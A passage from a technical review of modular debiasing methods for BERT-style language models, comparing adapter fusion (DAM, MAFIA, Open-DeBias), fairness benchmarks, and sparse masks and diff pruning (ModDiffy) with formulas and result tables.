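The four classes indicate that the count is for FDCL18. It leaves out the adapters because they are frozen by the third stage, but an operator has to store them too. The task adapter, listed separately, has about 14.2 million parameters. This corresponds to a hidden layer of width 768, the same as BERT's vectors, so the adapter has no bottleneck. Kumar's team chose the widths by tuning, with 48 as the smallest option, so a debiasing adapter has between 0.9 and 14.2 million parameters. A complete set of DAM modules for one attribute therefore has between 37 and 50 million parameters, or a third to almost half as many as BERT-Base.

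These counts also complicate the comparison with the single adapter trained on both goals, which has only 0.9 million parameters. Kumar and colleagues read DAM's advantage as evidence that it is better to learn the task and the debiasing separately, but DAM also had far more parameters. Tuning could have selected a wider hidden layer for the single adapter but did not, so width alone may not explain the gap. The fusion matrices could still explain some of it, since the single adapter has nothing comparable.

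A fusion layer is large because its three matrices have no bottleneck. *I2I* (2023), which proposes a way to initialise new adapters from old ones, estimates that the fusion layers for one task add 20–40% to the size of a pretrained transformer. DAM's 21.3 million parameters are about 19% of BERT-Base's size, just below that range.

### Do the debiasing adapters do the debiasing?

In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues examine the weights that the fusion layers assign to each adapter on a random 4% of the test texts. On all three datasets, the task adapter's weight is close to 1 and the debiasing adapters' weights are only slightly above 0. The three biographies in which the BIOS debiasing adapter received the most weight concern healthy eating, a group of dental practices and international security, none of which has an obvious connection with gender.

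The nine-point fall in leakage is hard to explain by mixing alone, because the debiasing adapter contributes so little to the mixture. Suppose one number in the vector encodes gender. In the task adapter's output it is +1 for women and −1 for men, and in the debiasing adapter's output it is always 0, since that adapter learned to remove gender. A mixture with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 gives +0.95 and −0.95. The signal is slightly weaker, but a probe can separate the two groups as easily as before.

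There are several ways around this. The debiasing adapter's output could be large enough to matter even with a small weight, or it could add variation that hides the gender signal. The fusion weights could differ between women's and men's biographies in a way that makes the groups harder to tell apart. A small change in an early layer could also grow through later layers.

More simply, training in the third stage can change the value matrix V so that it sets the gender number to zero, whatever the weights are. V also acts on the task adapter's output, it exists in all 12 layers, and the debiasing losses train it directly. If V does most of the debiasing, the debiasing adapters may be almost unnecessary, and the operator is really switching on a debiasing fusion layer.

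A control that trains the fusion layer on the same combined loss, but with only the task adapter, would help show whether the separately trained adapters are the reason leakage falls. With one adapter, the softmax weight is always 1 and the fusion layer reduces to V. If leakage still fell to about 59% on BIOS, the second stage of DAM would have added little. Kumar and colleagues did not report this control, so their results show only that the whole system reduces leakage.

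### One fusion layer for each combination?

With modular debiasing, an operator should be able to turn each of two adapters on or off, which gives four settings. A fusion layer makes this harder. In the softmax example, removing the third adapter raises the weights of the other two from 0.67 and 0.24 to 0.73 and 0.27. The formula still works because Q, K and V are the same for every adapter, but the fusion layer was not trained on the new mixture.

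Removing an adapter with weight w multiplies all the other weights by 1/(1 − w), at least in the first layer, since the inputs to later layers also change. Here the factor is 1.10. The debiasing adapters in DAM receive so little weight that the factor would be barely above 1, so the shift in weights is probably not the main problem. The value matrix V is a bigger concern. A fusion layer trained to remove gender and age may have erased both through V, in which case removing the age adapter would not restore the age information.

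For the PAN16 experiments, Kumar's team trained three separate versions of DAM, one for gender, one for age and one for both. The combined version reduced leakage of both attributes. The team reported no test of removing one adapter from it, so as far as the published evidence goes, each combination needs its own fusion layer. A widely used adapter library has the same default. According to its documentation, AdapterHub's *Adapter Activation and Composition*, fusing a list of adapters works only if the model already has a fusion layer that combines all of them.

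Some evidence from ordinary tasks suggests that fusion layers still work after adapters are removed. In *AdapterDrop*, Rücklé, Geigle and colleagues (2020) trained fusion layers over eight task adapters in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, then removed the adapters with the lowest average weight in each layer. With only two adapters left in each layer, accuracy was about the same and the model ran 68% faster. But they measured only accuracy, and their rule, applied to DAM, would remove the debiasing adapters first. Task accuracy would probably hold, but that would not show whether the remaining attributes stayed hidden.

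Rücklé's team also tested something closer to a remedy, leaving out adapters at random while training the fusion layer. When they dropped each adapter 75% of the time, the score on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, rose from 88.4 to 89.3, but the score on RTE fell from 85.4 to 80.9. A debiasing version could choose a random set of attributes for each batch, include only their adapters, and apply only their losses. One fusion layer might then serve every combination of attributes. However, V would have to keep age information when the age adapter is absent and help remove it when the adapter is present, and a fixed matrix cannot switch between the two by itself. The change would have to come from the debiasing adapters' outputs and weights, so this training might force those adapters to remove the attributes, as intended.

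### Related designs in larger models

Later researchers kept separate modules but changed how they interact. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (2025) compares three ways of using LoRA modules for fairer classification. The adversarial version alternates between training the task module and the sensitive-attribute module, with a gradient reversal layer between the two goals. This removes DAM's independent second stage, so a debiasing module can no longer be prepared before a task is chosen.

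Cui, Wang and Ning (2026), in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, came closer to a fusion layer. They want a Llama-based recommender system to make recommendations that don't depend on attributes such as the user's gender or age. For each attribute, they compute a projection, a matrix that removes the directions from which a classifier can predict that attribute. This is the null-space method that reduced accuracy so much on BIOS, extended with random features so that it can also capture non-linear patterns. A small trained gate takes the vector representing the prompt as input and assigns a weight to each attribute's projection. Several LoRA modules, each with its own gate, then restore the recommendation quality lost in the projection.

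The main difference from DAM is that the debiasing parts are fixed projection matrices calculated by a formula, so no adversary has to be trained and it is clear what each part removes. Cui's team report lower leakage for several attributes on two public datasets, with competitive recommendation accuracy. But blending can weaken each projection, since the gate's weights add up to 1. If the blend is a plain weighted average and the gender and age directions are perpendicular, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 leave half of each component in place, because neither projection affects the other attribute. Applying the projections in sequence would remove both components entirely, but Cui and colleagues avoid this because it also removes information the recommender needs.

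### Storage, retraining and the off switch

DAM stores one debiasing adapter per protected attribute and one task adapter per task. If every combination of attributes needs its own fusion layer, each task also requires 2^k − 1 fusion layers for k attributes, each with a task head. With three attributes, the seven fusion layers have about 149 million parameters, compared with 770 million in seven debiased copies of BERT-Base. With ten attributes, the 1,023 fusion layers have 21.7 billion parameters, roughly 200 times the size of the core model. Each combination takes about a fifth of the storage of a debiased copy, but the number of combinations still roughly doubles with each added attribute.

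Adding an attribute requires training one debiasing adapter, plus a fusion layer for each new combination the operator wants. Going from two attributes to three adds as many as four combinations. The existing adapters and fusion layers remain usable, so an operator who only needs all the debiasing on or all of it off has to train just one new fusion layer. The model also runs more slowly with each added adapter. Rücklé and colleagues found that a BERT-Base model with two fused adapters ran at 64% of the speed of a fully fine-tuned one, and at 38% with eight.

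Switching off all the debiasing works better with fusion layers than in a stack, because the core model's weights never change and the task adapter learned its task before any debiasing module was present. An operator can recover the original task system exactly by bypassing the fusion layers in all 12 transformer layers and restoring the task head from the first stage.

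## Fusing debiasing adapters for four or more kinds of bias

Kumar and colleagues fused at most two debiasing adapters, and their fusion layer needed an adversary for each attribute. Two later systems fuse four or five without adversaries. *MAFIA*, by Jain, Sathe and colleagues, covers gender, race, religion and profession in BERT and similar models. *Open-DeBias*, by Rani, Singh and colleagues, trains on five kinds of bias and tests the model on others.

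### Word pairs from Wikidata and a language model

Each adapter in *MAFIA* learns from text with swapped identity words, so it needs a list of word pairs. An earlier set had 57 for gender, 7 for race and 6 for religion. Jain's team built longer lists in three steps:

1. They collected identity terms from Wikidata, a public database of facts, using properties such as "ethnic group".
2. They gave each term to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model, with some example pairs, and asked for a counterpart. For "Persians" it produced "Arabs".
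3. They kept a pair only if both words were common enough in Google's book corpus.

This gave 68 pairs for gender, 156 for race and 86 for religion, for less than $10 in model fees.

The published lists are noisy. The race list in *MAFIA* pairs "knife" with "spoon" and "blood" with "sweat", and also includes religious pairs such as "Christian" and "Muslim". The example pairs for profession came from the gender list, so the model often produced gendered job titles, including "engineeress". The profession adapter is therefore partly a second gender adapter, and the four modules are not fully separate.

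Jain's team trained the adapters the same way as ADELE, with BERT frozen. Each adapter moved the CrowS-Pairs score for its kind of bias closer to the neutral 50. The gender score fell from 57.25 to 52.05, race from 62.33 to 58.92 and religion from 62.86 to 60.00. But the adapters damaged the model's language ability. Without an adapter, BERT preferred a meaningful word to a meaningless one in 84% of test cases. This fell to 70% with the gender adapter and about 80% with the race or religion adapter.

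### A fusion layer with no fairness goal

To use the adapters on a task, Jain's team freeze all four, run them in parallel, combine their outputs with a fusion layer, and stack a task adapter on top. They train only the fusion layer and the task adapter, using only the task loss. This is simpler than DAM's adversarial training.

The task loss does not reward fairness. The main task is to rate how similar two sentences are, on a scale from 0 to 5. The loss does not compare the model's rating of a sentence about a woman with its rating of the same sentence about a man. It penalises a difference between them only if that difference makes a rating in the training data less accurate.

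The fused model could still turn out fairer because MAFIA fuses only debiasing adapters. Their weights must add up to 1, so the fusion layer can't shift weight to an adapter that had no debiasing. DAM also included the task adapter in the fusion, and the fusion layer gave it nearly all the weight.

Blending dilutes each adapter's effect. Suppose one number in the vector encodes gender. The gender adapter shrinks it from 1 to 0.2, and the other three adapters leave it at 1. With equal weights, the blended value is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. By this reasoning, fusion should reduce gender bias less than the gender adapter does alone.

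### Results on sentence similarity

To measure bias, Jain's team put different identity words into the same sentence. For example, they compared "A child is playing on the ground" with versions about an Indian kid, an African-American kid and so on. They used seven gender identities, ten race terms and eleven religion terms. If the k versions receive the scores s₁, …, sₖ, the bias is the average difference between any two of them:

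Δ = 2 / (k(k − 1)) · Σ |sᵢ − sⱼ|, over all pairs i < j

For instance, scores of 3.0, 3.1 and 3.3 differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so Δ = 0.2. The table shows the results for BERT. Every set-up includes a trained task adapter. "Correlation" means agreement with human similarity ratings.

| Debiasing adapters | Correlation | Gender bias | Race bias | Religion bias | Average bias | Useful fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
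| None | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Race | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Religion | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Profession | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| One adapter trained on all the data | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| MAFIA (all four, fused) | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

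MAFIA has the highest correlation and the lowest average bias. Its gender score of 0.12 lies between the gender adapter's 0.09 and plain BERT's 0.18, which is consistent with the dilution example. But it matches the race adapter on race and does slightly better than the religion adapter on religion, which simple dilution would not predict.

### When a low bias score means very little

A model that gave every sentence pair the same score would have a bias of 0 and would be useless. The single-adapter models come close to giving uniform scores. Jain's team measured the variance of the scores for 1,000 ordinary sentence pairs. It was 0.23 for plain BERT, but only 0.05 with the gender adapter, 0.02 with the race adapter and 0.04 with the religion adapter.

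One example compares "A train has crashed into a valley" with a sentence about a man or a woman flying a plane. Plain BERT gives a similarity score of 1.25 for the man and 1.79 for the woman. With the gender adapter, the scores are 3.16 and 3.19, so the gap has almost disappeared, but the model now rates unrelated sentences as fairly similar. MAFIA gives 1.35 and 1.45, which are nearly equal and sensibly low for unrelated sentences.

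Useful fairness, the last column of the table, is their answer to this problem. With ρ for the correlation, it is

Ψ = ρ · (1 − Δ)

A constant score no longer helps, because it destroys the correlation. But Δ is so small in these experiments that Ψ mostly measures accuracy. If MAFIA had kept plain BERT's bias of 0.11 and improved only its correlation, its useful fairness would have been 0.84 × 0.89 = 0.75. About three quarters of the improvement from 0.69 to 0.77 therefore comes from better similarity ratings. A model can become more biased and still get a higher Ψ. In *MAFIA*'s appendix, the average bias of XLM-R, a multilingual model, rose from 0.13 to 0.22 and its gender bias from 0.11 to 0.46, but its useful fairness went from 0.18 to 0.57 because the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.72.

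Another option is to compare the bias with the normal spread of a model's scores. Gender bias is about 38% of the standard deviation of ordinary scores for plain BERT, 40% for the gender adapter and 31% for MAFIA. The comparison is rough because the spread comes from different sentences, but it suggests that MAFIA's improvement is partly real and that the gender adapter's is not.

### Spillover from one bias to another

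The table also shows spillover, the effect of a module on an attribute it was not trained to remove. The race adapter cut gender bias from 0.18 to 0.09, as much as the gender adapter did, but raised religion bias from 0.07 to 0.19.

The race adapter also had the narrowest spread of scores. Its gender bias is 64% of its standard deviation, compared with 38% for plain BERT, so its apparent benefit for gender bias probably comes from giving everything a similar score. A narrower spread should have reduced religion bias too, so it can't explain the increase there. That increase is also surprising because the race list contained several religious pairs.

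Larger models show spillover too. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four debiasing methods, none of which used adapters, on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, targeting one kind of bias at a time. The main score combines language ability with the absence of stereotyped preferences. It improved significantly for the targeted bias in only 20.6% of cases and got significantly worse in 31.5% of the tests on other biases. Religion had the largest spillovers in both directions, but its test has only 78 items, so small changes have a large effect on the score.

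### Synergy or extra capacity?

Jain's team attribute MAFIA's success to "synergy" between the debiasing adapters. A simpler explanation is that MAFIA trains about 25 times as many parameters on the task as the models without fusion. Those models train just the task adapter, which has 0.9 million parameters. MAFIA also trains fusion layers, and a standard set of these for BERT-Base has 21.3 million.

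The appendix to *MAFIA* helps separate the two explanations because it includes every combination of two or three adapters. A fusion layer has the same number of parameters however many adapters it blends, so capacity is equal for all of these combinations.

| Fused adapters | BERT: correlation | BERT: average bias | Multilingual BERT: correlation | Multilingual BERT: average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
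| None | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Gender, race | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Gender, religion | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Gender, profession | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Race, religion | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Race, profession | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Religion, profession | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| All except profession | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| All except religion | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
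| All except race | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| All except gender | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| All four | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.09 |

Extra capacity explains the accuracy gain well. In BERT, every fusion beats the model without debiasing adapters, whichever adapters it combines. The baselines also look undertrained. Plain BERT's 0.78 is well below the 0.89 that Lauscher and colleagues got by fine-tuning the whole model on the same task. RoBERTa, usually the stronger model, reached only 0.39. The similarity dataset has about 5,700 training pairs, and Jain's team trained for ten passes in batches of 512, or only about 120 updates. In such a short run, a model with many more trainable parameters could easily score higher. Multilingual BERT started at 0.80 and gained almost nothing from fusion.

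Capacity doesn't explain the bias results, since bias ranges from 0.07 to 0.22 among BERT models of the same size. Synergy doesn't explain them well either, because seven of the ten partial fusions in BERT are more biased than the model with no debiasing adapters. Adding race to gender and profession raises the bias from 0.08 to 0.19, and then adding religion lowers it to 0.07. If the adapters steadily reinforced one another, bias should not rise and then fall like this. The figures come without any measure of variation between runs, so chance could account for much of the pattern.

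Some independent evidence suggests that different biases share a mechanism. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) reports neurons in larger language models that carry a general awareness of bias across several bias types, and strengthening them made debiasing more stable across types. That makes synergy plausible but doesn't show that MAFIA uses it. A better test would fuse four adapters trained on Wikipedia text without swapped words, and repeat the training several times. If bias fell just as far, the debiasing adapters would not be responsible for the reduction.

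### Toxic comments and other languages

Jain's team also tested MAFIA on detecting toxic online comments, where classifiers often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one.

MAFIA's overall score, which combines several AUC values, was 0.89, compared with 0.88 for plain BERT and 0.86 or 0.87 for the single adapters. However, MAFIA did not reduce the fault that motivated the test, as both it and BERT had an AUC of 0.86 when harmless comments that mention an identity were compared with toxic comments that don't. The gain came from the opposite comparison, between toxic comments that mention an identity and harmless comments that don't, where AUC rose from 0.92 to 0.95.

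The classifier also improved by 1.33% on comments about mental illness, which none of the adapters covered. Jain's team count this as further evidence of synergy, but it was the smallest gain among the nine groups, and a classifier that had improved overall would also do better on these comments.

The cross-lingual test used debiasing adapters trained on English and a similarity test translated into seven other languages. With multilingual BERT, useful fairness (Ψ) rose in five of them, including from 0.52 to 0.62 in Hindi. It stayed at 0.57 in Italian and fell from 0.49 to 0.26 in Swahili. XLM-R improved in every language, but its English results show that Ψ can rise even when bias increases greatly. *Multiple-Debias* (2026) debiased the same two models using data in several languages. Only its version with prompt tuning consistently beat the original models on gender, race and religion.

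### Open-DeBias and questions with no answer

*Open-DeBias* puts fairness into the training loss. It uses BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about nine kinds of social bias. A typical item describes parents choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, then asks who is a good teacher. The right answer is "unknown" in the ambiguous version, because the text gives no reason to prefer either teacher, while the clear version contains the answer.

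Rani's team used RoBERTa-Large and DeBERTa-V3-Large, another relative of BERT. Training had three stages:

1. They fine-tuned the whole model on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and then froze it.
2. They placed adapters before and after the feed-forward sub-layer in every transformer layer, and trained five sets, one for each of five kinds of bias, on 500 BBQ questions each.
3. They trained fusion layers on the same 2,500 questions together.

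For clear questions, the loss only measures whether the answer is right. For ambiguous ones, it has a second term:

L = L_answer + λ · KL(uniform ‖ p)

Here p contains the probabilities of the answers other than "unknown", rescaled to add up to 1. KL measures how far they are from being equal. The term is 0.22 if the model gives the male teacher 0.8 and the female teacher 0.2, and 0 if it gives each 0.5. The model therefore learns to choose "unknown" and not to prefer either person.

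On BBQ, DeBERTa with fused adapters was accurate even on kinds of bias that the adapters had not been trained on. It correctly answered 96% of ambiguous and 99% of clear questions about nationality, and 95% of ambiguous and 91% of clear questions about physical appearance. XLM-R with adapters trained only on English reached 84% accuracy on a Korean version of BBQ.

It is less certain that fusion was the reason. The fully fine-tuned comparison model scored about 33%, which is chance for three options, so its training had evidently failed. A single adapter trained on age questions got 49% of the ambiguous appearance questions right, but it was trained on only a fifth as much data. The most useful comparison, one adapter trained on all 2,500 questions, is missing. Using three adapters instead of five, or a different set of five, made little difference. This suggests that the adapters learn something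 general, such as "choose 'unknown' when the answer isn't in the text".

Training on one kind of BBQ question doesn't always help with the rest. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on gender questions only. Overall accuracy improved for all the other attributes, but accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. The training data included both ambiguous and clear questions, but the loss had no term for keeping the remaining answers equally likely.

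### OpenBiasBench

BBQ questions follow the same format for every kind of bias, so Rani's team built a broader test, OpenBiasBench. They gave 150,000 image captions to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and asked it to suggest possible biases and write questions about them. The cleaned set has 473,602 questions in 31 categories, from race and disability to weather and dog breeds. Two people checked a sample of 5,000.

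They trained new adapters on 300 questions from each of five categories (age, gender, geography, size and weather), then tested DeBERTa on those five categories and the other 26. The table shows accuracy for some of the social categories not used in adapter training.

| Category | Original DeBERTa, ambiguous | Original DeBERTa, clear | Open-DeBias, ambiguous | Open-DeBias, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
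| Physical appearance | 26% | 73% | 91% | 98% |
| Family status | 12% | 27% | 96% | 89% |
| Race | 5% | 25% | 99% | 81% |
| Occupation | 18% | 51% | 99% | 18% |
| Culture | 35% | 57% | 99% | 7% |
| Socioeconomic status | 23% | 33% | 98% | 0% |

In the first three categories, the model learned to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. In the last three, it probably answers "unknown" almost every time, even when the text contains the answer. This doesn't show in the overall accuracy because nearly all the questions in those categories are ambiguous. For socioeconomic status, overall accuracy is 97%, even though accuracy on clear questions is 0%.

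The problem also occurs with kinds of bias covered in training when the question format changes. RoBERTa with adapters trained on BBQ, including its age category, got 100% of OpenBiasBench's ambiguous age questions right and 0% of the clear ones.

The original DeBERTa is also a weak baseline, because it had no training in answering questions. The model trained only on the RACE dataset scored 88% overall on race, compared with 92% for Open-DeBias. The difference was much larger on culture, 37% against 87%, but most of Open-DeBias's gain there comes from answering "unknown" more often.

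Open-DeBias improves scores less on tests without an "unknown" option. On CrowS-Pairs, RoBERTa's average distance from the neutral value of 50 fell from 17.6 to 9.8 points, but its preference often changed direction, as when its age score went from 66.7 to 34.5. On StereoSet, the stereotype score fell only from 56 to 55. Open-DeBias seems to do more to teach a model when to withhold an answer than to remove the underlying associations.

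### Adding or removing an adapter

Jain's team expect product teams to add and remove MAFIA's adapters easily. As with DAM, the debiasing adapters are reusable, but no one tested a trained model after removing one. If each combination needs its own fusion layer and task adapter, the 11 combinations of two or more adapters require about 244 million parameters per task, over twice the size of BERT-Base. As in a stack, the operator also needs another task adapter to run the model without debiasing. Open-DeBias has no separate task adapter, so switching it off restores the model trained on RACE.

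No study from 2026 appears to fuse four or more social-bias adapters in a larger model. Some recent systems switch a module on or off for each input, as Lan and colleagues do with their gender module, instead of blending several.

Choosing among several modules is harder. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025) trained a router to pick image debiasing, text debiasing, both or neither. The paper addresses misleading shortcuts in models that process images and text, not social bias, but the routing problem is similar. The router picked "neither" for 92.7% of 2,409 inputs, and it identified only 6.5% of the cases that needed image debiasing and 13.3% of those that needed text debiasing. A social-bias router that missed as many cases would leave most biased answers uncorrected, however good the modules were.

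## Sparse weight differences and masks

A debiasing module that changes the model's existing weights takes up little space if it changes only a few of them. Researchers have tried two forms. A mask multiplies each weight by 0 or 1, which either removes the weight or leaves it unchanged. A difference subnetwork is a sparse set of numbers to add to particular weights.

### One weight, two kinds of module

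Suppose one of the model's weights is 0.8. The gender mask has a 1 at this position and the age mask has a 0. With sparse weight differences instead of masks, the gender subnetwork adds 0.1 to the weight and the age subnetwork subtracts 0.3.

| Modules switched on | Weight with masks | Weight with differences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Age | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0.6 |

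Masks combine by multiplication, so a weight remains only if every mask keeps it, and adding a mask never restores a deleted weight. If each mask deletes a random tenth of the weights, two masks leave 81% of them and ten leave 35%. Weight differences combine by addition, so they can reinforce each other or cancel out. The risk is overshooting, since ten modules that each add 0.1 to the same weight would raise it from 0.8 to 1.8.

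A mask can be rewritten as a difference, since setting a weight of 0.8 to zero is the same as adding −0.8. But if two masks remove the same weight, adding both differences gives 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.8, which reverses the weight's sign instead of making it zero. The operator therefore still has to multiply the masks, even after storing them as differences.

### Masks for dialect and for dataset shortcuts

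Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers*, used masks to separate toxicity from race in tweets. They kept BERT's weights fixed and trained two masks over its last six layers, one to produce a vector for toxicity and the other a vector for race. The loss pulls together the toxicity vectors of tweets that have the same toxicity label but different race labels, and pushes apart those with the same race label but different toxicity labels. It does the reverse for the race vectors. The loss also penalises every weight that both masks keep.

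In the training set, 85% of the toxic tweets had the race label "Black", compared with 15% of the other tweets, so a model could learn to use race to predict toxicity. The test set was balanced.

| BERT set-up | Toxicity accuracy | Race leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no mask | 68.2% | 76.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 70.4% | 93.0% |
| Fine-tuned against an adversary | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| Masked weights | 70.4% | 59.8% |
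| Masked activations | 71.4% | 63.5% |

Masking the weights gave the lowest leakage without reducing accuracy. The paper describes its race labels as self-reported, but Hauzenberger and colleagues list the paper among studies that assigned such labels with a probabilistic model, so "race" here probably means dialect.

An operator can't turn off debiasing separately with these masks, because the toxicity mask both performs the task and hides race. Multiplying the two masks would leave very few weights in the last six layers, because training pushes the masks to keep different weights.

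*Debiasing Masks* (Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) came closer to a removable module, although it targeted shortcuts in datasets, not social bias. In MNLI, for example, sentence pairs with the word "not" are often contradictions, and when a pair shares many words, one sentence often follows from the other. A model can exploit both patterns without understanding the sentences. Meissner's team froze the weights of a BERT model already fine-tuned on the task and trained a mask. Their loss gives less importance to examples that a deliberately weak model gets right, since a weak model probably relies on shortcuts.

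The mask raised accuracy from 62.0% to 68.7% on HANS, a test designed to expose the word-overlap shortcut. Retraining the whole model with the same kind of loss gave 67.1%. The mask lowered ordinary MNLI accuracy from 84.4% to 81.9%. Deleting weights seems to help a little by itself, because a mask trained with an ordinary loss reached 64.2% on HANS.

The same mask lowered accuracy on sentences with negation words from 78.5% to 75.6%. A mask trained against another weak model, which is given only the second sentence of each pair, reached 79.0% on those sentences but only 64.3% on HANS. Meissner and colleagues did not report a test of both masks together, which is the obvious next step.

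### Diff pruning, step by step

Difference subnetworks come from Guo, Rush and Kim (2020), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning with Diff Pruning*. They wanted to adapt BERT to many tasks while storing very little for each one. The core weights θ stay fixed, and each task gets its own difference δ:

θ_task = θ + δ

To save space, nearly all the entries of δ must be exactly 0. The direct approach is to add a fixed penalty λ to the loss for every entry that isn't 0. But this count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as an entry leaves 0 and is flat everywhere else, so it gives gradient-based training no direction. Guo's team therefore split each entry into two parts:

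δ = m ⊙ w

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Here w is the size of the change, and the mask m determines whether it applies. The mask acts on the weight changes, so a 0 leaves the core weight as it was.

During training the mask is random. It follows the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, designed for deleting weights during training. For each entry, the computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates

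s = σ(log u − log(1 − u) + log α)

m = min(1, max(0, (ζ − γ) · s + γ))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and each entry has its own trainable log α. The constants γ < 0 and ζ > 1 stretch s beyond the range from 0 to 1, and the second line clips the result to that range. As a result, m is often exactly 0 or 1, but it can also take values in between, which let gradients reach log α.

The chance that an entry is active, meaning that m is above 0, has a simple formula:

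P(m > 0) = σ(log α − log(−γ/ζ))

Adding up these chances gives the expected number of non-zero entries. Unlike the actual count, this sum changes smoothly with log α, so training can reduce it. The full loss is

L = L_task + λ · Σ σ(log αⱼ − log(−γ/ζ))

Guo's team set γ = −1.5 and ζ = 1.5. This makes log(−γ/ζ) = 0, so the chance that an entry is active reduces to σ(log α). The mask value becomes 3s − 1.5, clipped to between 0 and 1. When log α = 0, s equals u, so draws of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 give m = 0, 0.6 and 1. If w = 0.04, the weight changes by 0, 0.024 and 0.04, respectively.

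Training starts with log α = 5, which makes the chance σ(5) = 1/(1 + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.993. Almost every entry is active at first, and the penalty has to deactivate entries. When log α is −5, the chance is 0.007. (Guo's paper uses α for what Louizos's team call log α. Reading 5 as α itself would give 0.833.) The values w start at 0, so the model begins as an exact copy of the core model.

Each active entry adds a penalty of λ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, so changing all 110 million weights of BERT-Base would give a total penalty of about 14. For comparison, guessing evenly among the 28 occupations in BIOS gives a task loss of 3.3.

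The penalty doesn't produce an exact number of nonzero entries in δ, so Guo's team follow it with magnitude pruning. They keep a fixed share of the entries, those with the largest absolute values, and set the rest to 0. They then fix the mask and retrain the remaining values. Even without magnitude pruning, skipping the retraining lowered the average score on GLUE validation data from 84.9 to 81.4.

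A structured version also adds one shared mask value for each weight matrix or constant vector, so training can drop a whole group at once. An entry is active only if its own mask and its group's mask are both above 0, which has a probability of 0.993² ≈ 0.987 at the start of training.

The structured version changed only 0.5% of the weights in BERT-large and averaged 80.6 on GLUE test data, the same as full fine-tuning. The unstructured version averaged 79.4. Ordinary fine-tuning followed by magnitude pruning and retraining averaged only 75.5, so much of the method's success comes from learning which weights to change.

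### ModDiffy: one difference subnetwork per attribute

Hauzenberger and colleagues adapted diff pruning to debiasing and called the result ModDiffy. The core model first learns the task. Each protected attribute then gets its own difference subnetwork, trained on the sum of three losses:

- **Task loss:** the error of the task head when it reads z from the changed model, θ + δ.
- **Debiasing loss:** either gradient reversal or maximum mean discrepancy, applied to the same z.
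- **Sparsity loss:** the penalty on the expected number of non-zero entries in δ.

All the modules share one task head. Hauzenberger's team argue that this keeps every module's output in the same embedding space, so the modules can be added together. With separate heads, the gender and age modules could rearrange z in different ways, each suited to its own head, and adding the modules might then produce vectors that neither head could use.

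The shared head restricts the modules less than this suggests. In the published settings it has no hidden layer, so on a two-class task such as PAN16 its prediction depends on a single direction in the 768-dimensional vector z. The gender and age modules can change z along the other 767 dimensions without affecting the task loss. With the 28 occupations in BIOS, the prediction depends on at most 27 directions.

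ModDiffy has two training schedules. In post-hoc training, the core model and task head finish learning the task and then stay frozen while the modules train. In parallel training, every batch first updates the core model and the head on the task, then updates each module in turn.

Only post-hoc training leaves the original model unchanged. Removing δ gives back θ, and both θ and the task head are the ones the operator had before any debiasing. Removing δ after parallel training also gives back θ, but that θ was trained alongside the modules. The debiasing steps update the shared head, which then affects the core model's next update. The operator gets a working task model, but not the one that ordinary fine-tuning would have produced. Hauzenberger et al. did not report this model's accuracy or leakage with its modules off, so it is hard to know how much it differs.

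### Leakage with one protected attribute

The table shows leakage on BERT-Base, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets for adversarial training. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy.

| Set-up | BIOS gender, adversarial | FDCL18 race, adversarial | BIOS gender, MMD | FDCL18 race, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without debiasing | 67.2% (0.7) | 93.0% (0.4) | 67.2% | 93.0% |
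| Debiased fine-tuning | 56.9% (0.9) | 84.5% (3.9) | 61.7% | 87.3% |
| One subnetwork for task and debiasing | 62.4% (0.3) | 66.8% (3.7) | 63.2% | 91.8% |
| ModDiffy, post-hoc | 61.6% (0.7) | 66.0% (1.2) | 64.5% | 91.1% |
| ModDiffy, parallel | 53.7% (1.5) | 75.4% (3.7) | 58.8% | 85.5% |

Accuracy hardly varies, from 84.1% to 84.5% on BIOS and from 81.2% to 82.0% on FDCL18.

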